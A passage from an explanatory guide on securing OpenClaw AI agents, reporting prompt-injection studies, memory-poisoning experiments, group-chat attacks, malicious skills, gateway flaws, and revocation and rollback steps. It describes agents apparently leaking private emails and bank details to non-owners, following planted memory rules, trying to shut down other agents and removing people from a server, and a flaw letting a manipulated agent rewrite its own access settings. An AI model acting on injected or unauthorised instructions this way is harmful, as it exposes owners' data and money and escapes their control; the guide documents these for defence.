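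*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the least formal test, which is also the closest to the plumber's email. Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails.

| Test | Agent or model | Where the injected text was | Attacks that succeeded |
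|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | OpenClaw with five models | Email | 2% to 20%, depending on the model |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same | A to-do list on the machine | 0% to 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same | An online tutorial | 0% for four models, 20% for the fifth |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | OpenClaw with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Material for legal tasks | 65.0%, 59.1% and 12.5% |
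| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex and Claude Code | Emails, files and web pages | 23.3% and 16.7% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 13 models | Tool, coding and computer-use tasks | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Irarrázaval | OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 | Email | None of over 6,000 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had very different results in three of these tests. It followed one of the 50 hostile emails in Zhao and colleagues' set, an eighth of the attacks in the legal tasks, and none of Irarrázaval's 6,000. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Irarrázaval gave his agent a few lines of rules against revealing secrets or running commands from email. He also told it not to reply, so attackers got little feedback. At first he fed it emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest. It recorded in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise.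 An agent that receives one hostile email among a hundred ordinary ones doesn't get that warning.

The attacks on legal work were also harder to recognise. One of the most successful kinds changed the recipient of an email that the agent was already meant to send, and it worked on GPT-5.2 up to 88.2% of the time. A changed address looks less suspicious than a request for a file of passwords.

An attacker can also try more than once. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for attacks on Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Repeated attempts therefore helped the attacker, but much less than if each had an independent 17.8% chance, in which case eight would have been enough to reach that level. Safeguards reduced the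 figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Most of these results come from models of early 2026, and developers have since released newer ones, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes. A newer model isn't necessarily proportionately safer. In the public contest, a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

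Even failed attacks can do harm. The flood of email to Irarrázaval's agent cost him more than $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the agent's mail account for three days.

### Instructions that outlast the message

An injected instruction can take effect later. OpenClaw keeps its agent's memory and standing instructions in files that the agent can edit, and it adds the main instruction files to the prompt at every turn. An instruction that gets into one of these files keeps working after the owner deletes the email it came from.

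Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in two stages in *MemHarmBench*, with four combinations of agent and model. In one example, an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers check that the agent has stored the rule, delete the note, and open a new session in which the user asks for a routine summary. The agent completes the summary and names the attacker's company as the recipient.

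When such a rule came from outside content and the agent had stored it, the agent followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions. On average, in 56% of sessions the agent followed the rule and finished the user's task without any suspicious behaviour. These figures exclude cases where the agent never stored the rule. The first task also made storing a rule more likely by asking the agent to adopt a working convention. The study therefore shows how much harm a poisoned memory can do, but gives a poor estimate of how often an ordinary email would poison one.

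Shapira and colleagues saw a similar attack on a live OpenClaw agent. A researcher who was not the agent's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for a Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added invented holidays, each with special rules. After a reminder to check the constitution, the agent tried to make other agents shut down. It also removed people from the server, following a list of banned members in the same document.

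Removing that researcher from an allowlist would have stopped their messages, but the link would have stayed in the agent's memory. Anyone the owner still admitted could have triggered the rules by mentioning the date.

### Everyone admitted shares the agent's authority

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, attacks that used no disguise had the highest success rate. The attacker joined a WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack group that included the agent, mentioned it by name and asked for the harmful action. All 75 of these attacks succeeded, 15 for each of the five models.

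The researchers had set the group policy to "open", which they describe as OpenClaw's default, although the project's current instructions give an allowlist as the default. The gateway therefore admitted every member of the group, so the tests show what a person can do once admitted, not whether an allowlist can keep people out. In these tests, that included turning off the server's firewall and sending money from the owner's wallet.

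Zhao and colleagues traced part of the cause to how OpenClaw labeled text. It labeled text from emails and files as tool results, but it gave a group member's message the same label as the owner's, so the model could not reliably tell that a request from the group came from someone other than the owner. A separate restriction reserved certain tools for the owner, but a group member could still ask for harmful actions that needed only unrestricted tools.

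Shapira and colleagues' study is the best available account of what happens when non-owners instruct a live agent over a longer period. The six agents, two running Claude Opus 4.6 and four running the open model Kimi K2.5, had unrestricted command shells. Non-owners asked them to list and transfer files, run commands and disclose email, and the agents complied with most of these requests.

One researcher claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent emails to help with a fault. The agent sent 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine messages. Another agent refused to give out a social security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the email itself, the agent sent the whole text, including that number and bank details.

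The agents also refused some requests, including one to forge an email's sender and one to alter stored data directly. The study was designed to find failures and doesn't estimate how common they are. Its agents also had far more access than a careful owner would give. But the researcher who got the 124 records needed no technical skill, and an owner who gives a talkative colleague access to the agent takes on much the same risk.

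The software around the model also affects what an admitted person can achieve. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) tested six agents from the OpenClaw family against 205 attack cases. With the same Kimi K2.5 model, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8.3% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.7% on KimiClaw, a hosted variant. Requests to explore the system were the hardest to block, succeeding more than 65% of the time on average across the agents, probably because administrators also routinely list accounts and services.

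Once a device is paired as a node, OpenClaw treats actions on it as those of a trusted operator. The agent also receives the output of each command run on the node, so malware there could inject text into that output.

The gateway's shared secret gives its holder the most access, with full operator rights over HTTP. The configuration file can contain this secret. If it does, and injected text leads an unsandboxed agent to send the file to an attacker, the attacker gains operator rights from anywhere they can reach the gateway's port.

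### How an agent could rewrite the access rules

Access rules are settings, and OpenClaw lets its agent change some settings through a tool called `gateway`. Before April 2026, the tool checked each change against a list of protected settings that the developers maintained by hand. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the program gained new settings faster than the developers extended the list. A manipulated model could therefore change how commands run, where the gateway forwards credentials, how it handles encryption, and what operators may do, and these changes survived a restart.

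Only the owner's agent could use the tool, but the developers still rated the flaw as high severity because they don't consider the model trusted. Version 2026.4.23 reversed the logic, so the tool now refuses every change except to a short list of settings for prompts, models and whether people must mention the bot in groups to get a reply. A manipulated agent could presumably still make itself answer every message in a group, but only from people the group's allowlist admits.

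According to OSV, a second flaw, CVE-2026-35621, let a device with only write access change a setting that should have required admin access. The gateway checked for admin access when a device changed the configuration directly, but not when it sent the chat message `/allowlist add`, which changed the same setting. The developers had already added the check to two similar commands, `/config` and `/plugins`, but had overlooked `/allowlist`. They fixed it in version 2026.3.24.

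The flaw undermined the advice to give a phone only limited access. A thief with such a phone could have added their own Telegram account to the allowlist. Revoking the phone's access would not have removed that account, so the thief could have kept instructing the agent from anywhere.

In both cases the developers correctly decided who should be able to change a setting, but enforced that decision on only some of the routes to it. Suwansathit and colleagues find the same pattern throughout the OpenClaw advisories. Each part of the program checks separately whom to trust, so an attacker can combine small gaps in several parts.

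### From a tool call to a command

Their main example combines three flaws, none rated critical in the advisories, so that a single tool call can lead to command execution on the owner's machine.

In OpenClaw, a tool call could include the address of the gateway to connect to, and the code accepted any address. A model that had read hostile text could therefore name the attacker's server. The client then connected to that server and sent its access token as part of the usual login. With a further flaw in the node software, which runs commands on the owner's machines, the attacker could get from there to the host without ever logging in with their own credentials.

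The first half of this path resembles CVE-2026-25253, in which a link gave OpenClaw's control page the address of an attacker's server. The developers had to fix the same mistake separately in the messaging code and the agent's tools. In the messaging code, the gateway now ignores a supplied address and uses its configured one. An overlay would not have blocked the leak in either case.

### Malicious skills

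An owner can also install a skill that contains an attacker's instructions. OpenClaw adds the skill's instruction file to the model's prompt, and the model treats that text as if the owner had written it. Suwansathit and colleagues found no check of a skill's signature or integrity at installation.

A skill called "yahoofinance" on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, claimed to provide stock data but contained no function to retrieve it. Its instructions required the user to first download and run a helper program, which was malware. The agent presented this as a normal installation step, and a user who trusted the agent ran the program by hand. OpenClaw's rules on commands did not apply because the agent had not run anything.

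Wang, Ba and colleagues cite a finding by the network company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. Vulnerabilities are usually mistakes rather than signs of malice, but the figure is still a good reason to install few skills and to read each one's instruction file first, which takes a few minutes. An owner should be especially wary of any skill that asks for a separate download.

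### Limiting the damage

Some injected text will get past the model, so the owner has to decide how much the agent can do when that happens. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collects 543 pieces of security advice from OpenClaw users on Reddit and sorts them into seven groups. Restricting the network is one group, and the others are least privilege, isolation, monitoring, review of add-ons, care with credentials and human approval. These are users' recommendations, and nobody has measured how well most of them work.

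**Taking away tools** is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if the attacker has complete control of the model. If the agent has no tool for sending mail, the plumber's note can't make it forward ten messages. The agent in Zhao and colleagues' tests could read the inbox and write to outside addresses, and one of the attackers' five aims, forwarding a summary of private email, required both.

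Limiting an agent's tools takes away some of the convenience that led the owner to install it. An agent that can't send mail can draft a reply, but the owner has to send it. One compromise is to have a second agent with almost no tools read email and web pages, and to keep the powerful agent for the owner's direct requests. In OpenClaw, however, an unsandboxed agent can by default read every other agent's conversations, so the powerful agent could still come across hostile text in the second agent's transcript. Sandboxing the second agent doesn't hide its transcript, so the owner also has to restrict what the powerful agent can look up, using the settings `tools.sessions.visibility` and `tools.agentToAgent`.

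Running the agent's commands in a sandboxed container keeps them away from the owner's files, the gateway's configuration and its stored credentials. Setting this up takes time, and some tasks fail because a program or folder is missing. Each folder the owner then shares with the container weakens this protection. Suwansathit and colleagues count 39 advisories about OpenClaw's containers, two of them critical, and found that the strength of the isolation depended entirely on how the container software was configured. A sandbox for commands also doesn't restrict a mail tool that runs outside it.

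**Approval for commands.** OpenClaw can ask a person for approval before it runs a command, but doesn't by default. Approval suits rare and serious actions. If the agent asks thirty times a day, the owner will probably start approving without reading. A task that starts overnight may also have to wait until morning for approval.

Automatic rules can reduce the number of questions an owner has to answer. Zhao and colleagues added a filter for suspicious text and a set of rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this defence cut the number of successful attacks from 46 of 169 to none. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the rules sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. These results are encouraging, but the researchers wrote seven of the rules to protect specific targets of their attacks, such as the wallet. They tested the defence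 with only one model and don't claim that it would stop other attacks. An owner would have to write rules for their own accounts and would get more interruptions as the list grew.

A list of permitted commands gives less protection than it appears to. OpenClaw's command policy accounts for 77 of the 470 advisories, mostly because it checked a command by its text, and the same command can be written in many ways. For example, some programs accept shortened option names, and the busybox tool can act as dozens of other programs. OpenClaw describes its command approvals as a guide to the operator's intent and recommends sandboxes and separate hosts for strong protection.

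**Separate credentials.** The agent should have its own email account, a model key with a spending limit, and read-only access to a calendar if it doesn't need to make changes. Anything it leaks is then less useful to an attacker, and the owner can cancel it without losing their own accounts. Google suspended the address of Irarrázaval's agent, and if he had used the same account for his own mail, he would have lost access to that too. Separate credentials give the owner more accounts to maintain and some manual work, such as forwarding messages that the agent should see.

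Credentials can leak without any attacker. Akhond and colleagues reconstruct one such case from a user's report. The owner asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent searches the configuration files, finds passwords and includes them in its answer. Keeping secrets out of the folders where the agent works prevents this, although some programs look for them there.

**Settings the agent can't write.** Updating to version 2026.4.23 or later closes the known route for the agent to change these settings through the `gateway` tool. An unsandboxed command may still be able to edit the configuration file directly, because it runs under the same account as the gateway. The owner can prevent this by running the agent's commands under a different account or in a sandbox that excludes the configuration folder, but must then make configuration changes personally.

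The same protection is worth extending to the agent's standing instructions, since an attacker who can change them can influence every later session. Memory is harder to protect because the agent has to write to it to retain what the owner says. A reasonable compromise is to make the instruction files read-only and leave the memory writable, with the owner checking it from time to time for rules about payments, recipients or links that they don't remember setting.

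Model choice also matters, and its main cost is money. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate of the five models in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and Irarrázaval's few lines of rules seem to have helped it. But it still did everything that members of an open group asked, so removing a tool is better protection than relying on a strong model.

The first step for the owner on the train is to remove the tools for sending mail and running commands from any session that reads other people's email. The second is to give the agent a separate mail account. Together these take perhaps an hour, and they would have made the plumber's note harmless even if the model had followed it.

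### Whether access control should come first

Zhao and colleagues' figures support the OpenClaw developers' order of identity first and model last, although the developers have an interest in that order because it makes the owner's settings responsible for most failures. An undisguised request from an admitted group member worked every time, while a disguised request in an email worked between 2% and 20% of the time. With Opus 4.6, 15 of the 18 successful attacks came through group chat, and an allowlist limited to the owner should have stopped all 15. Such an allowlist takes a few minutes to set up and doesn't reduce what the owner can do with the agent.

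The opposing argument is that each action after login has to be checked, because what an admitted session will do can't be predicted at login. The same figures give this argument a good deal of support, since only 15 of the 169 attacks came from a person whom the gateway could have refused. The other 154 arrived in emails, files, web pages and code that the agent read for its own user.

| Model | Successful attacks through group chat | Successful attacks by other routes | Success rate without group chat |
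|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 3 | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 13 | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15 | 31 | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | 15 | 32 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 35 | 22.7% |

For the last three models, a perfect allowlist would not have stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks. These shares depend on the researchers' mix of attacks, and a real owner might receive hostile emails every week but never encounter a hostile group member. Still, the table shows that access control can remove a larger share of the remaining risk when the model is better at resisting injected text.

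Zero trust already requires repeated checks of the user and the device, and Google's BeyondCorp made them at every request. But repeating these checks would not have caught the plumber's note, because the agent would have forwarded the messages under the owner's authority, just after the owner had instructed it from an enrolled phone. Suwansathit and colleagues make the same point about OpenClaw's command policy, which receives a legitimate-looking tool call and can't detect that a stranger prompted it.

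A useful check after login must therefore examine the action itself. Zhao and colleagues' rules were based on the tool's action, its target, and whether the session had already taken in suspect material. For example, a rule could let the agent send mail freely until it reads a message from outside, then require approval for any new recipient.

Such checks also miss some attacks. In the expense example, the agent wrote the summary the user wanted, but with the wrong company in it. No rule about tools would block writing a summary, and only someone who knew the right company would notice the error. A person still has to check payments, recipients and legal documents before they go out.

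Access control is the right first step for almost every owner, because it takes little effort and because other limits are unlikely to hold if strangers can instruct the agent directly. The next step depends on what the agent reads. If it handles only the owner's files and requests, stronger logins and installing updates promptly may be worth more than elaborate rules. If it reads email or browses the web, a second login in front of the gateway would not stop instructions planted in that content, and the owner's time is better spent reducing what the agent can do.

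## Testing the setup and withdrawing access

A forgotten port forward or a leftover wildcard rule can let strangers reach the gateway without producing an error message. The owner can find such mistakes by trying to connect as an outsider would. The tests below assume the home server described earlier, where the gateway listens on loopback behind Tailscale Serve, the overlay rule admits only a phone and a laptop, and the Telegram allowlist contains one number.

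| Test | Expected result | What another result probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the home's public address from a different network | No open ports | The router forwards a port, or a container publishes one |
| Open the gateway's address on an overlay device that the rule leaves out | The page does not load | The default policy or another broad rule is still active |
| Open the control page in an unpaired browser on the laptop | "disconnected (1008): pairing required" | A Tailscale login replaced pairing, or the gateway treated the browser as local |
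| Message the bot from an unknown Telegram account | No reply | The policy is "open" or "pairing", or the list includes that account |
| Use the owner's phone, laptop and Telegram account | All three work | The gateway may be down, which would make the other results meaningless |

For the scan, the owner can connect the laptop to a phone's hotspot, turn Tailscale off and run the free scanner nmap. OpenClaw suggests `nmap -sT -p 1-65535 <public-ip> --open`, which tries every TCP port. IPv6 addresses need a separate scan. If port 18789 is open, running `lsof -nP -iTCP:18789 -sTCP:LISTEN` on the server shows which address the gateway is listening on. If it is a loopback address, another program or device is forwarding the traffic.

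The scan can't detect Funnel, because Funnel traffic arrives through Tailscale's servers. The owner should also open the gateway's Tailscale web address on a device with Tailscale turned off. If the control page loads, Funnel is on.

The unpaired-browser test is the easiest to misread. A private window works because it has no stored device key, but it must be on the laptop, since the gateway can automatically approve browsers on its own machine. The owner should not use the `openclaw dashboard` command for this test, because it creates a single-use link that gives the browser lasting administrator access, according to OpenClaw's *Connect and pair*. CoClaw's *Control UI* notes that the page may load before the gateway refuses the connection, so seeing the page does not mean the test has failed.

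With Serve's default settings, the private window may connect without approval because the gateway accepts the laptop's Tailscale login. An owner who wants to approve every browser has to turn off `allowTailscale`. The owner then has to enter the shared secret in the private window before the pairing message appears.

Silence from the bot is weak evidence on its own, because OpenClaw also stays silent under the "pairing" policy when its queue of requests is full. The owner should check the configured policy and then send a message from the approved account. If the bot belongs to any groups, the unknown account should also mention the bot there.

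Once approved access works, the owner can ask the agent to run a harmless command that the gateway is configured to block or hold for approval, and check that it does. OpenClaw advises making one exposure change at a time and repeating the checks after each. Otherwise the owner won't know which change caused a failure.

### What the security audit checks

OpenClaw's built-in audit, `openclaw security audit`, checks the gateway's settings for mistakes. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends running it after any configuration change and before exposing the gateway to a network. The basic command reads the configuration, file permissions and messaging policies. *Security audit command reference*, an outside description of the code, says the basic command does not contact the running gateway.

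Adding `--deep` makes the audit connect to the gateway and scan installed plugins and skills for suspicious code. According to OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, the scan covers at most 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB. A "scan truncated" warning means the audit left some files unread, so the owner has to read them or remove the plugin or skill.

The audit's severity labels need interpretation. It marks trusted-proxy authentication as critical even when the owner has set it up correctly, because the proxy then controls access. It also flags unrestricted command execution, which is the default for a single trusted operator. OpenClaw advises first fixing open messaging policies on agents with tools, then public network exposure.

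According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the `--fix` option changes common open group policies to allowlists and tightens file permissions. It does not replace secrets, disable tools or change the address on which the gateway listens.

A gateway can pass the audit and still be exposed. OpenClaw's published list of checks, which it describes as incomplete, doesn't include the home router's port forwards or the overlay's access rules. The audit also can't detect whether a paired phone has been stolen, and it doesn't search OpenClaw's own code for flaws. GitLab's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026) describes one such flaw, which even perfect settings would not have prevented. The gateway could skip the device check if a client supplied a token that the gateway had not yet validated.

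Owners can also suppress findings they have accepted. The report then includes a permanent notice that it is filtered. A hijacked agent with permission to run commands may be able to add a suppression, so owners should investigate any they don't remember adding.

### A phone left on a train

Suppose the owner leaves the phone unlocked on a train. The phone is a member of the overlay, has the OpenClaw app's device tokens and is logged in to Telegram. The owner once pasted the gateway's shared secret into a notes app. The owner still has the laptop, which has admin access.

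The owner should withdraw the phone's access before looking for it. Flavio Copes' *Operate and choose*, part of a Tailscale course, gives the rule as "Revoke, then investigate", because re-enrolling a recovered device takes only minutes. The table lists the steps in order.

| What the phone holds | How to withdraw it | When it takes effect | What a thief can do if the owner misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
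| Overlay membership | Remove the phone in Tailscale's admin console | Immediately | Reach the control page, perhaps without needing a token |
| Telegram account | Set the gateway's Telegram policy to "disabled", then end the phone's Telegram session | When the gateway loads the setting; a restart makes sure | Instruct the agent from anywhere |
| Login account used for Tailscale | End the phone's session with Google, GitHub or another provider | Depends on the provider | Enrol the phone again |
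| Device tokens | Remove the phone from the gateway's device list | Immediately on current versions | Use the app again if the phone regains a network path |
| Shared secret | Set a new one and update the laptop and any scripts | Immediately, or after a restart in the cases below | Get full operator access from any device that can reach the port |

Removing the phone from the overlay comes first because it also makes the device tokens and the shared secret useless from the phone, as long as the phone has no other route to the gateway. Telegram messages don't cross the overlay, so this step doesn't block them. Disabling the Telegram channel comes next because a thief needs only a few seconds to type an instruction. This also locks the owner out of the bot, but laptop access still works.

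A thief who can use the login account can undo the first step. Tailscale's *Remove a device* warns that a removed device can rejoin without an administrator's permission if device approval is off. Even with approval on, a thief who has the only administrator's login could approve the phone. Cloudflare's *Device registration* describes the same weakness, where a revoked device registers again automatically if its user can still log in.

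At the gateway, `openclaw devices list` shows the phone's ID and `openclaw devices remove <device-id>` deletes its entry. The similar commands `rotate` and `revoke` are less suitable because, according to OpenClaw Playbook, `rotate` issues a new token for a device that remains approved, while `revoke` cancels the token for only one role. The phone has two roles, so revoking only its node token would leave its operator token working.

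Replacing the shared secret and removing the phone are separate steps. Connections that use device tokens continue after the secret changes, and removing the phone leaves the secret unchanged. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* says that a new secret takes effect without a restart only if the authentication mode stays the same. Changing a password supplied through an environment variable requires a restart. Once the new secret is in effect, the owner should try the old one to confirm that it fails.

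If the lost account were on WhatsApp, ending the thief's session could take longer. IDCARE's *WhatsApp security* notes that logging back in ends all other sessions, but the owner may first need a replacement SIM card. If the gateway shares the owner's WhatsApp account, logging back in would probably disconnect the agent too. The gateway's own "disabled" setting is the better first step because it doesn't depend on WhatsApp.

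The owner still has to check what the thief did before losing access. If the phone had full access, the thief could have used it to approve another device or add a Telegram account to the allowlist, and removing the phone would not undo either change. If the device list contains an unfamiliar device, `openclaw devices clear --yes` removes every paired device, and the owner can then replace the secret and pair the known devices again. Restoring an old backup afterwards is risky because it could bring back the phone's approval.

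### Connections that survived revocation

Whether access ends "immediately", as in the table, depends on the software version. OSV's *CVE-2026-34503* (2026) reports that before version 2026.3.28, removing a device or revoking its token did not close open connections. A thief with the app open could have stayed connected after the owner saw the phone disappear from the list. OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026) reports the same mistake, fixed in version 2026.3.31, in the command that replaces a device's token.

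The shared secret had this problem too, according to OSV's *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33666 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) lists 2026.4.8 as the fixed version. A worse flaw affected owners who kept the secret outside the configuration file and referred to it by name. The gateway read the secret once at startup, so before version 2026.4.15 the old one could still open new connections after the owner replaced it. OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026) rates that flaw critical.

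GitLab's *CVE-2026-53843* (2026) describes a later flaw that let a device restore its node access after the owner had revoked it, if its pairing session was still open. Version 2026.5.26 fixed the flaw, according to Corgea's *Duplicate Advisory*.

In each case the developers had updated a stored record without ending everything that relied on the old one. Restarting the gateway after revoking access is an easy precaution that closes every connection and makes the gateway reload its secrets. An owner who isn't sure which version is running should always do it.

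A team faces similar delays at the identity provider. Cisco's *Permanently unenroll a device* tells administrators of its zero-trust product to remove the user from the identity provider before unenrolling the device, and warns that the removal may take up to 30 minutes. That order prevents re-enrolment, but half an hour is a long time if an attacker has the laptop. For an agent gateway, the administrator should cut the device's connection first and then disable the account. Tailscale's *Deleting and suspending users* says that suspending a user stops all of that person's devices from exchanging traffic, so the administrator doesn't have to find each one.

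### Emergency rollback

The lost phone is a simple case because the owner knows which credentials are at risk. If the agent has sent messages nobody requested, or an unknown device has appeared, the owner should stop the gateway first and work out the cause afterwards. Before restarting it, the owner can apply a configuration like this one, adapted from OpenClaw's rollback plan:

```json5
{
  gateway: { bind: "loopback", tailscale: { mode: "off" } },
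  channels: {
    telegram: { dmPolicy: "disabled", groupPolicy: "disabled" }
  },
  tools: {
    exec: { security: "deny", ask: "always" },
    elevated: { enabled: false }
  }
}
```

OpenClaw's own steps for withdrawing access set the gateway to loopback and disable direct messages on four platforms. A gateway behind Serve is already on loopback, so the owner also has to turn Serve off to stop remote access. If the owner started Serve or Funnel by hand, or runs another proxy or tunnel, they have to stop it directly. Group messages have their own policy, so the owner has to disable them separately on every platform in use.

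The last two settings stop the agent from running commands, even harmless diagnostic ones, and turn off elevated mode, which can let approved senders run commands outside the sandbox. The owner can still investigate from an ordinary terminal. Anyone away from home will lose remote access at this point unless they have another way in, such as SSH.

The owner should then replace the gateway's token, the keys for model providers and the tokens for messaging accounts, because an intruder who could run commands may have copied everything in the gateway's state folder. If there are signs in the logs that the intruder ran commands outside a sandbox, the owner should reinstall the machine first, or the intruder may copy the new secrets too.

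The owner should save the logs early, because OpenClaw writes them by default to `/tmp/openclaw`, which many systems empty at restart. The conversation transcripts are in `~/.openclaw/agents/<agentId>/sessions/`. The owner should look for unfamiliar senders, tool calls nobody asked for, and changes to the listening address, login settings, messaging policies or plugins. An intruder with access to the same user account could have edited these files, so a clean log doesn't prove that nothing happened.

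After removing unexpected senders and wildcards, the owner reruns the deep audit. The owner then restores access one route at a time, starting with the laptop, and runs the relevant test from the first table on each route before restoring the next.

### A maintenance routine

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every week | Install updates, run the deep audit, and repeat the unpaired-browser and unknown-account tests |
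| Every month | Review the device lists in OpenClaw and Tailscale, the approved senders and the permitted groups; repeat the outside scan; try the backup way in |
| Every 90 days | Replace the keys for model providers |
| Immediately | Install fixes for login, pairing or messaging flaws; replace the gateway's secret after a lost device, an unknown pairing or a leaked configuration |

Weekly updates are worth considering even for a home server, because the advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues counted arrived at about six a day. At that rate, an owner who updated monthly could be running software with nearly 190 published flaws, compared with about 44 with weekly updates. Many of those flaws would be in features the owner doesn't use, and the rate may have fallen since April. But the login code is still changing. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* lists changes to authentication and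 credential isolation in version 2026.11.3, released on 10 November.

Attackers also find exposed gateways quickly. The honeypot operators Cruz quoted saw the first probes within minutes. An overlay gives the owner some extra time to patch the gateway, but no extra time to patch its messaging adapters.

Updates can introduce flaws as well as fix them. The error that let unapproved devices give themselves admin access affected only versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24, so it exposed the owners who updated promptly. This is a reason to repeat the tests after each update, but not to postpone updates, because they fix far more flaws than they introduce.

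The monthly review has to cover both device lists because neither one updates the other. Uninstalling the Tailscale app doesn't remove a device from the network, so an old phone can stay listed long after its owner has sold it. The control page or the command line is a better place to review senders than the configuration file, because the file omits accounts approved through pairing, which current versions of OpenClaw keep in a database.

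*OpenClaw Security Hardening*, a guide by the OpenClaw user digitalknk, suggests replacing provider keys every 90 days and keeping session logs for 7 to 30 days. Replacing keys limits how long an unnoticed copy stays useful, but a spending limit protects the owner sooner. An owner who reviews the logs monthly needs to keep them for the full 30 days.

Device key expiry dates belong in a calendar. Flavio Copes' *Automation and device trust* gives 180 days as the default lifetime of a Tailscale device key, so a laptop enrolled in December will need a new login in June, perhaps while its owner is travelling. Tagged machines normally have no expiry, so the gateway's machine will stay connected without attention. A forgotten tagged server will also stay connected until someone removes it by hand.
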